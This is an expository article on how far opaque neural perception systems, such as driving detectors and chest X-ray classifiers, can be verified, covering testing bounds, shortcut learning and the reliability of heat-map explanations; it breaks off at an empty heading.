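# Opaque AI systems that rely on sensors: whether they can be trusted, and what verification can establish

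## What an opaque perception system is and what it means to verify one

A perception system turns raw sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or X-rays, into statements about the world that a person or another system acts on. For example, a car brakes when its perception system detects a pedestrian, and a radiologist takes a second look at a lung that the system has flagged. Most perception systems now rely on neural networks, which are trained on examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. Such a network is opaque in the sense that anyone with access can inspect all its parameters and still not learn from them why it gives a particular output.

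Aircraft, railways and nuclear plants already depend on software whose failure can kill. The methods used to justify confidence in that software mostly rely on a designer being able to explain the design. Designers can't explain learned perception systems in this way, so confidence in these systems needs a different basis.

### From an image to a decision

A frame from a car's forward camera might be 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives about 2.8 million numbers. The first layer slides small filters across the frame. At each position, a typical filter covers a patch of three by three pixels. It multiplies the patch's 27 numbers by 27 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Sixty-four filters produce 64 new grids of numbers, and the next layer does the same kind of arithmetic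 on those grids. After dozens of layers, the network outputs a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every category of object. If one box scores 0.83 for "pedestrian" and the engineers have set the threshold at 0.5, the system reports a pedestrian at that spot. From then on, the car's software uses that report instead of the pixels. A chest X-ray classifier works in much the same way but may give a single score for the whole image.

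In a car, the perception system's output feeds into a longer chain of steps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a vehicle that senses, works out its own position, perceives, predicts what others will do, plans, checks the plan, moves, and then observes the consequences. This is a closed loop because what the car does now changes what its camera records next. An error in one frame may vanish in the next, or it may lead the car into a position where the errors get worse.

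A training program sets the network's weights; engineers don't choose them one by one. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the process. Engineers collect images and label them, for instance by drawing a box round every pedestrian. They choose the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of layers, and a loss function, a formula that expresses the gap between the network's output and the label as a single number. The training program then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The engineers test the result on images they held back, change the architecture or the settings, and train again until they are satisfied with the score. Training changes only the numbers in memory, not the code that multiplies and adds them.

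Anyone who has those numbers can recompute any output exactly, but cannot tell from them why the network produced it. A weight of 0.0137 in the twentieth layer means nothing by itself, because its effect on the pedestrian score depends on thousands of other values that differ from image to image. The network may respond to legs, but it may also respond to the stripes of a crossing, because most pedestrians in the training images stood on crossings. The stripes would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably do so elsewhere. A network that relies on them can score as well in testing as one that relies on legs. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, are meant to distinguish these cases. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output.

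### How engineers assure ordinary software

Airliner software has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C. Development starts from high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Each piece of code then carries a trace to its requirement, which can be as simple as the comment in Aravantinos and Diehl's example, where the number REQ_123 appears just above a function. Tests check the requirements in turn. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) treats tracing in both directions as central to the standard. Such tracing reveals code with no requirement, which may do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no code, which somebody probably forgot.

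Most of this is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Validation means checking that the system does what people need in the real world. A car can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its specification never mentions wheelchair users. Its software may then meet the specification perfectly and the car may still hit one.

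The high-level requirement for a pedestrian detector is easy to write: recognise pedestrians in urban traffic. But Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements for such a task generally cannot exist, and their argument is hard to refute. If engineers could break the task into steps precise enough to code, they would have coded them. They tried for decades in computer vision, and neural networks outperformed the programs they wrote. The US Federal Aviation Administration reached the same view in 2024. According to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, learning breaks the links between levels of requirements, because the designer can neither derive requirements that describe the trained network nor show that they cover the level above.

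Aravantinos and Diehl suggest replacing the low-level requirements with the training images, the architecture and the training settings. Each image traces to an entry in a "domain coverage model", a breakdown of the situations the system will meet, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. This tracing can expose gaps, such as a dataset with no roundabouts, but it does not justify any particular weight. Without low-level requirements there are also no low-level tests, and nobody can expect the system to pass 100% of the tests that remain.

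A neural network with frozen weights usually gives the same output for the same input. An engineer can run one frame through a frozen detector a thousand times and get 0.83 each time. The FAA roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and describes the fixed kind as deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives a common explanation for why neural networks fit DO-178C poorly, which is that they violate the standard's assumption of determinism. That explanation seems wrong, or at least misplaced. The problem is that no derivation leads from the requirement to 0.83.

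### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) label *S*, *E* and *Φ* in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A verification program takes all three and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. Chip designers use such programs routinely, but the paper offers no formula for *Φ* when the system is a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

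For a pedestrian detector, *Φ* would have to be a condition on 2.8 million numbers that holds exactly when the frame shows a pedestrian, whether standing, crouching, half hidden by a van or blurred by rain. A rule that sorted every possible frame correctly would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Pneumonia is even harder to specify because it is a lung infection, not a pattern on film, and other conditions can cast a similar shadow. When the image is not enough to make the diagnosis, no condition on its pixels could be the right specification.

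Engineers often make do with partial specifications, which *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) defines as necessary conditions for a system to be correct. The usual one for image networks is local robustness, which requires that very slight changes to the pixels of a given image do not change its label. Tools can prove this for some networks, but a network that labelled every image "road" would also meet the requirement. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that, beyond robustness and similar properties, most of what people want from a perception network cannot be formally specified.

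*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as the specification. Engineers train a network *g* to recognise stop signs, rather than describing the signs in logic, and then try to prove that the driving network *f* slows the car whenever *g* detects one. The proof only relates two opaque networks, so it doesn't cover real stop signs that *g* misses.

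A network can also avoid images altogether. The collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu takes in quantities such as the position of another aircraft, so engineers can write its safety properties as inequalities and prove them. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that this approach bypasses the problem of perception.

Seshia and colleagues prefer to leave the recogniser unspecified and specify the whole vehicle instead, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Anyone can state that requirement precisely without referring to pixels. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing such systems in simulation, follows the same approach. But a proof about the vehicle needs an environment model, *E*, that covers everything the vehicle may meet, including how it will look to the camera, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list the relevant variables for a city street at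 rush hour. Moving the difficulty from the specification to the environment model is still progress, because engineers can state and dispute assumptions about the environment, and sometimes monitor them while the car drives.

### Claims about the network, the system and the world

Once the specification applies to the vehicle, it matters a great deal whether a piece of evidence is about the network, the whole system or outcomes. A claim about the network concerns its inputs and outputs, for example that a detector found 99% of the labelled pedestrians in a set of test images. A claim about the whole system concerns its behaviour, for example that a car with this detector, planner and brakes keeps at least a metre away from every pedestrian. A claim about outcomes concerns what happens to people, for example that fewer pedestrians get hurt where these cars drive.

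None of these follows from another without further argument. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames and the camera takes ten frames a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing one person for a full second would be 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10²⁰. But misses may cluster. The 1% might consist of people in dark coats at night, whom the detector misses in every frame. The network's score would be the same, but the car would overlook one pedestrian in a hundred. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes the related point that an overall figure for the network is enough to prove a guarantee about the system only if perception failures do not correlate with failures of other components.

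The outcome depends on other people as well as the system. A car that brakes for a shadow may behave as its designers intended and still cause a rear-end collision, and a radiologist may overlook a correct warning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a shift away from focusing on the performance of algorithms in isolation, which implies that too much of the existing evidence concerns the network alone.

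Claims at every level also depend on conditions. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which a system is meant to work. Engineers can divide it into narrow slices. One slice in Salako and Muhammad's example is urban driving by day on dry roads, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It can occur inside the design domain as well as outside, and the effect can be large. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, puts the average loss of accuracy under noise, blur, bad weather and similar corruptions at 18 to 41 percentage points across five benchmarks.

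Because nobody can foresee every shift, many designs add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system in use and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. In Salako and Muhammad's car, the monitor either allows each proposed manoeuvre or intervenes, which can mean handing control to a simpler fallback channel that brings the car to a low-risk state. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that a monitor has no ground truth to compare with at run time. The truth can be hard to establish even afterwards. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, only a reconstruction of what would otherwise have happened can show whether the braking prevented a collision or was pointless.

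A safety case uses such material as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a vehicle, the evidence might include a test score for the network, a proof about the fallback channel and a record of road trials. The quality of the safety case depends largely on whether the argument shows how each of these supports the claim about the vehicle.

### What testing can show about rare failures

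If nobody can trace the network to requirements or specify its task, we can still run the system and count its failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established methods of assurance, which makes this kind of evidence more important. Its limits are also easier to calculate than those of other kinds of evidence.

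Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *λ* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* failure-free hours. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this means that if the rate were any higher, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

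| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running non-stop | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers need over 50% more hours to establish the same bound.

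The last row is civil aviation's requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure from one system alone over 30 years. The rule exempted software faults, which they thought unreasonable. They also explain that such reliability is hard to verify by observation, because an observer who starts with no prior knowledge and has watched a system run for some period without failing can give only even odds that it will run for as long again.

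In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Per hour, that target is ten times stricter than the one in the table's last row. At that rate, one unit on test would take an average of 1.14 million years to show its first failure, and 10,000 units tested together would take 114 years.

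Butler and Finelli then ruled out two other ways to establish a program's reliability. The first was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the fitted trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be fixed, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The second was redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input,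 the next is more likely to fail there too. This should worry anyone who hopes to use one network to make up for another's failures, since some inputs, such as a pedestrian in fog, are hard for any camera.

Neither paper concerned machine learning. Testing could not demonstrate these rates for conventional software either, and tracing provides evidence of careful work but not a failure rate. Unlike conventional software, learned perception also lacks the evidence that tracing provides.

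The 3/*n* rule also depends on assumptions that road and hospital data strain:

- The trials must be independent. A monitor that checks the same pedestrian ten times in a second has not faced ten separate tests, and Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate at best.
- The system must not change. Strictly, a retrained network starts again from zero hours, although developers retrain all the time.
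- The test conditions must be representative of use. A million miles in dry suburbs are weak evidence about snow.

Records can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can be dangerously optimistic.

Cheaper computing has shifted the limits somewhat. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that simulation makes very long tests feasible, but add that one must then doubt the test equipment and whatever judges the answers right or wrong. For a camera system, the rendered images are also in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what anyone can show depends on the system and the other evidence available.

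Other evidence can reduce the amount of road testing needed, depending on how strong it is. Zhao and colleagues assume that an assessor has some confidence in the design before testing begins, perhaps because a simple emergency-stop subsystem contains no machine learning and engineers have verified it by traditional methods. Say the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at least a hundred times lower than the target rate *λ*. By their formula, under the most pessimistic reading of that belief, the assessor needs about 0.75/*λ* failure-free hours to become 95% sure that the target is met. That is roughly a quarter of the hours needed under the 3/*n* rule, though the 95% here is the assessor's degree of belief, unlike the 95% in that rule. For a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, a hundred cars would have to drive continuously for a month. For a target of one failure in a billion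 hours, the total is still 750 million hours.

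## Chest X-ray classifiers and what heat maps can show

Counting failures is much easier for an X-ray classifier than for a car. Hospitals keep large archives of images with diagnoses attached, so developers can test a classifier on held-back images and have a score the same day. That score predicts performance elsewhere only if the images there resemble the archive. This assumption failed for pneumonia, and the reasons explain much of the interest in heat maps.

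### Ranking patients by hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

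AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's images (34.2%) than in the NIH's (1.2%) or Indiana's (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled those images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. As a result, the hospital an image came from was by itself a good predictor of its label.

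How good can be worked out from the case counts. Suppose someone ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient:

- Of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, or 91.5%.
- Of the 138,648 X-rays without pneumonia, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, or 20.1%.
- Take a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without. The chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731, and the ranking gets all these pairs right.
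- The chance that both come from the same hospital is 0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.252. These pairs are ties, so they contribute half of that, or 0.126.
- The ranking gets the remaining 1.7% of pairs wrong.

The AUC is therefore 0.731 + 0.126, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images, where the proportions differ slightly.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the pooled network's overall AUC of 0.931. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least about 98% of the pairs correctly when the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other patient was at the NIH. Networks trained on a single hospital did about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750), so pooling raised the overall score without making the network any better at comparing two patients in the same hospital.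 The pooled network did have the best result in Indiana, where the other two scored 0.756 and 0.725, but Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error overlap heavily.

A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. This shows that the images contain enough information to identify the hospital, but not that pneumonia classifiers use it. To test whether they do, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the AUCs for hospital alone are calculated for each split as above, and the other AUCs are measured.

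| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | AUC, new patients at the same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on the hospitals it was trained on. That improvement is well established. Its score in Indiana seemed to fall, but this is less certain because there were 39 cases, and the 95% interval around the score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

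The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays as inpatient or emergency-department images without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one manufacturer's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

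### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside data

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset, using 408 positive images that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the NIH's 112,120 images as negatives. The resulting network did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on a second dataset also did well on its own sources and poorly on the first dataset, even though the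 second dataset had looked much safer because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region.

The researchers first used heat maps to identify features that the classifiers might be wrongly relying on. Besides the lungs, the maps often highlighted the edges of the image, the patient's shoulders, and the "L" or "R" markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they would pass for positive ones, and the reverse. This network altered the lungs, as real disease would, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

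Then they tested the suspicion by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by almost 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these swaps had a larger effect than the marker swap in the negative image, and none did in the positive one.

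DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a classifier at hospitals that contributed no training data is not enough, because a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. For instance, if more men than women have the disease in both places, a network that infers sex from the X-ray will predict the disease better in both. They found that networks could detect a patient's sex at hospitals they had not been trained on, and that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their two datasets. So even the half of the performance that survived the outside test came partly from shortcuts, and they conclude that only a minority of the total performance reflected the disease.

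Zech and colleagues give an example of a shortcut that would work almost everywhere but still make the classifier useless. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it with a chest tube, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A network that detects tubes will score well on any hospital's archived X-rays. But in an emergency department, it may miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

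For DeGrave and colleagues this makes explanation a prerequisite for clinical use. Whether heat maps can bear that weight depends on how they work.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used heat-map methods in medical imaging. It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, the last one that still keeps track of position. By that point DenseNet-121 has reduced an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with 1,024 numbers in each cell. In other words, there are 1,024 small grids, known as feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern that proved useful in training. Grad-CAM then takes five steps:

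1. Run the X-ray through the network, keeping the feature maps and the raw score for pneumonia.
2. For each feature map, calculate how much the score would change if the number in each of its 49 cells rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The average of the 49 gradients is the map's weight.
3. In each cell, multiply the number from every feature map by that map's weight and add up the results.
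4. Replace negative totals with zero, which leaves only the cells that push the score up.
5. Stretch the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

If *y* is the score and *A*ᵏ(*i*,*j*) is the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, the map's weight is *α*ₖ = (1/49) Σ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ(*i*,*j*), summed over all cells. The heat map's value in a cell is max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ᵏ(*i*,*j*)), summed over all feature maps. With two feature maps of weight 0.5 and −0.2, a cell containing 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and appears bright. A cell containing 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so it stays dark.

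The resulting map is coarse. If the original X-ray is 2,000 pixels wide, each cell covers a square almost 300 pixels across, and the smooth contours on the screen come from the stretching in the last step. A cell's numbers also depend on pixels well outside it, because every layer mixes each position with its neighbours. The map shows where the classifier responded, but not why. If the lower left lung is highlighted, the cause might be fluid or the grain of one manufacturer's scanner.

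Some shortcuts are spread across much of the image. Zech and colleagues used 100 NIH images to make a related kind of map for their network that recognises hospitals. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The metal marker in the corner stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average over the whole image.

### Heat maps from random networks

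A heat map, also called a saliency map, should change when the network it is meant to explain changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a coat might be labelled "shoe", and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. That network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

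Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how the score responds to changes in each pixel, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed.

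With Integrated Gradients, another popular method, the positive and negative values in the maps no longer matched the original after randomisation, but the outline of the bird in the test image was still visible. This is probably because the formula multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between each pixel and a baseline such as a black image, so a bright object on a dark background tends to show up whatever the weights are. This matters for the COVID-19 study because DeGrave and colleagues used a close relative of Integrated Gradients, and side markers are bright objects on a dark background. They describe the method as provably guaranteed to give importance only to pixels that matter, but their marker swap is much better evidence than that guarantee because it did not depend on the map being right.

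Later work suggests that a heat-map method's result can depend on the network tested and the design of the test. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that draw boxes round objects. They found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the heat-map method. On their scale, Guided Backpropagation scored 7 with one detector and 1 with another, though they judged this by eye from 15 images. They also mention that Guided Backpropagation passes Yona and colleagues' reformulated version of the test. Passing shows only that the map depends in some way on the network's weights, so the map may still highlight the wrong place.

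A tougher test is to compare heat maps with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 chest X-rays as a reference. Three other radiologists and seven heat-map methods, applied to trained classifiers, then marked the same findings. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference was 24% worse than the three radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often. For lung lesions, which tend to be small, its overlap was 76% worse. It had better overlap than the radiologists for two diffuse findings, one of them consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. An accurate classifier didn't always produce good maps. The classifier's AUC for tubes, pacemakers and other devices was 0.969, but the hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

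This comparison cannot distinguish between two possible causes of a poor map. Either the classifier relied on something other than the device and Grad-CAM correctly showed that, or the classifier relied on the device and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area. In the second case, a hospital might reject a sound classifier because of a bad explanation.

### What a clean heat map is worth

A heat map might reveal a shortcut even if it cannot show that none exists. Testing this requires networks whose shortcuts are known in advance. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of training images. To confirm that a network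 relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and required the network to switch more than 85% of them to the class with the planted signal. For comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

When a network relied on the tag and the image contained one, the heat maps highlighted it, which gives some support to the first half of the modest view. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on the dog images, the score was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. On the hand X-rays, the score was higher when the network relied on the tag, as expected (0.65 against 0.56). A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to run an experiment like the marker swap, but it doesn't by itself prove that the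 network relies on the marker.

The second half of the view is better supported. All the heat-map methods struggled with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A network can pick up sharpness inside the lungs as easily as elsewhere, and its heat map would then highlight the lungs as if the network were detecting disease.

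Heat maps can still help rule out a specific shortcut. If an engineer suspects that a classifier relies on corner markers, and a method that reliably highlights markers when networks depend on them leaves the corners dark in hundreds of images that contain one, that is decent evidence against the shortcut. But the engineer has to know what to look for. *Mask of Truth* (2025) criticizes shortcut detection in general for the same reason: it often investigates one type of bias and needs prior knowledge of it.

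Adebayo and colleagues (2022) go further and conclude that heat maps give no useful warning of an unknown shortcut when the available images don't contain it. Their results for the tag are less decisive. For three of the four heat-map methods, maps from the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer with only one network can't make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues from a different measure that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

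### Whether people notice a faulty model

Even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, no group rejected the faulty classifiers, and the median rating was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among people who were warned, the median was still 3 with heat maps. It fell to 2 only with a method that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names, such as "stripes", so that method helps only users who already suspect the right concept.

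The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger randomised experiment from 2023, in which doctors did not do much better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied them.

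The researchers also built deliberately biased models. One predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted bone, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points could easily be chance (the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). These heat maps were about as clear as such explanations get, since they highlighted the wrong part of the body, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. The study used written cases, and a doctor who had used one system for months might learn to read its maps better.

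Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors choosing drug doses. Advice from an AI changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations were unrelated to whether the explanations had influenced them, which is a good reason to discount surveys in which clinicians report liking heat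 maps.

### Prerequisite or false hope

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued almost the opposite of DeGrave and colleagues in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They argued that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver what advocates promise, such as justified trust and less bias, in decisions about individual patients.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different users of the explanation. DeGrave and colleagues were investigating a classifier, with thousands of images and plenty of time to follow up each suspicion with an experiment, whereas a doctor on a ward has one patient and one heat map. The experiments with clinicians mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues about heat maps on the ward, while the marker swap supports DeGrave and colleagues about their use in the laboratory. The laboratory success does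 not show that a heat map on the doctor's screen makes the system safer.

Researchers still disagree about what to rely on instead. Ghassemi and colleagues favour thorough validation, both inside and outside the developer's own hospital. The objection from the COVID-19 work is that a classifier can use the same shortcut to do well on both internal and external tests. This seems right for tests on archived X-rays. It is a weaker objection to a trial that measures patient outcomes when doctors use the system, because a classifier that was really detecting chest tubes would do badly there. But a trial can't establish whether its result will hold with a new scanner, and knowing what the classifier relies on would help us judge that.

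*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) advises regulators against requiring explanations. A substantial proportion of the AI-based devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are opaque, so such a rule would at present mean requiring post-hoc explanations.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the choice between opaque models with explanations and opaque models without them. For high-stakes decisions she wants models that are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow how the model itself reaches its output. Her objection to post-hoc explanations is partly logical. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about it somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. (Provable explanations, which guarantee that the highlighted inputs are enough to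 fix the output, exist for small networks but are a different thing from the heat maps in hospitals.)

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are too weak for images. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that linear models and decision trees often lack the capacity for such complex data, and describe a basic trade-off between performance and transparency. Rudin disputes that the trade-off is general. Another argument for interpretable models is that even a less accurate one might do patients more good if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

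For X-rays, an interpretable design might first score a list of named findings, such as "shadow in the lower left lung", and then combine those scores using a short formula with visible weights. The formula would be easy to follow, but a network would still have to score each finding from the pixels, and it could use the corner marker to do so, like any other network. A radiologist could check each finding against the image, which seems a real advantage over a coloured patch, although the step from pixels to findings would remain as opaque as before.

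### Editing the image

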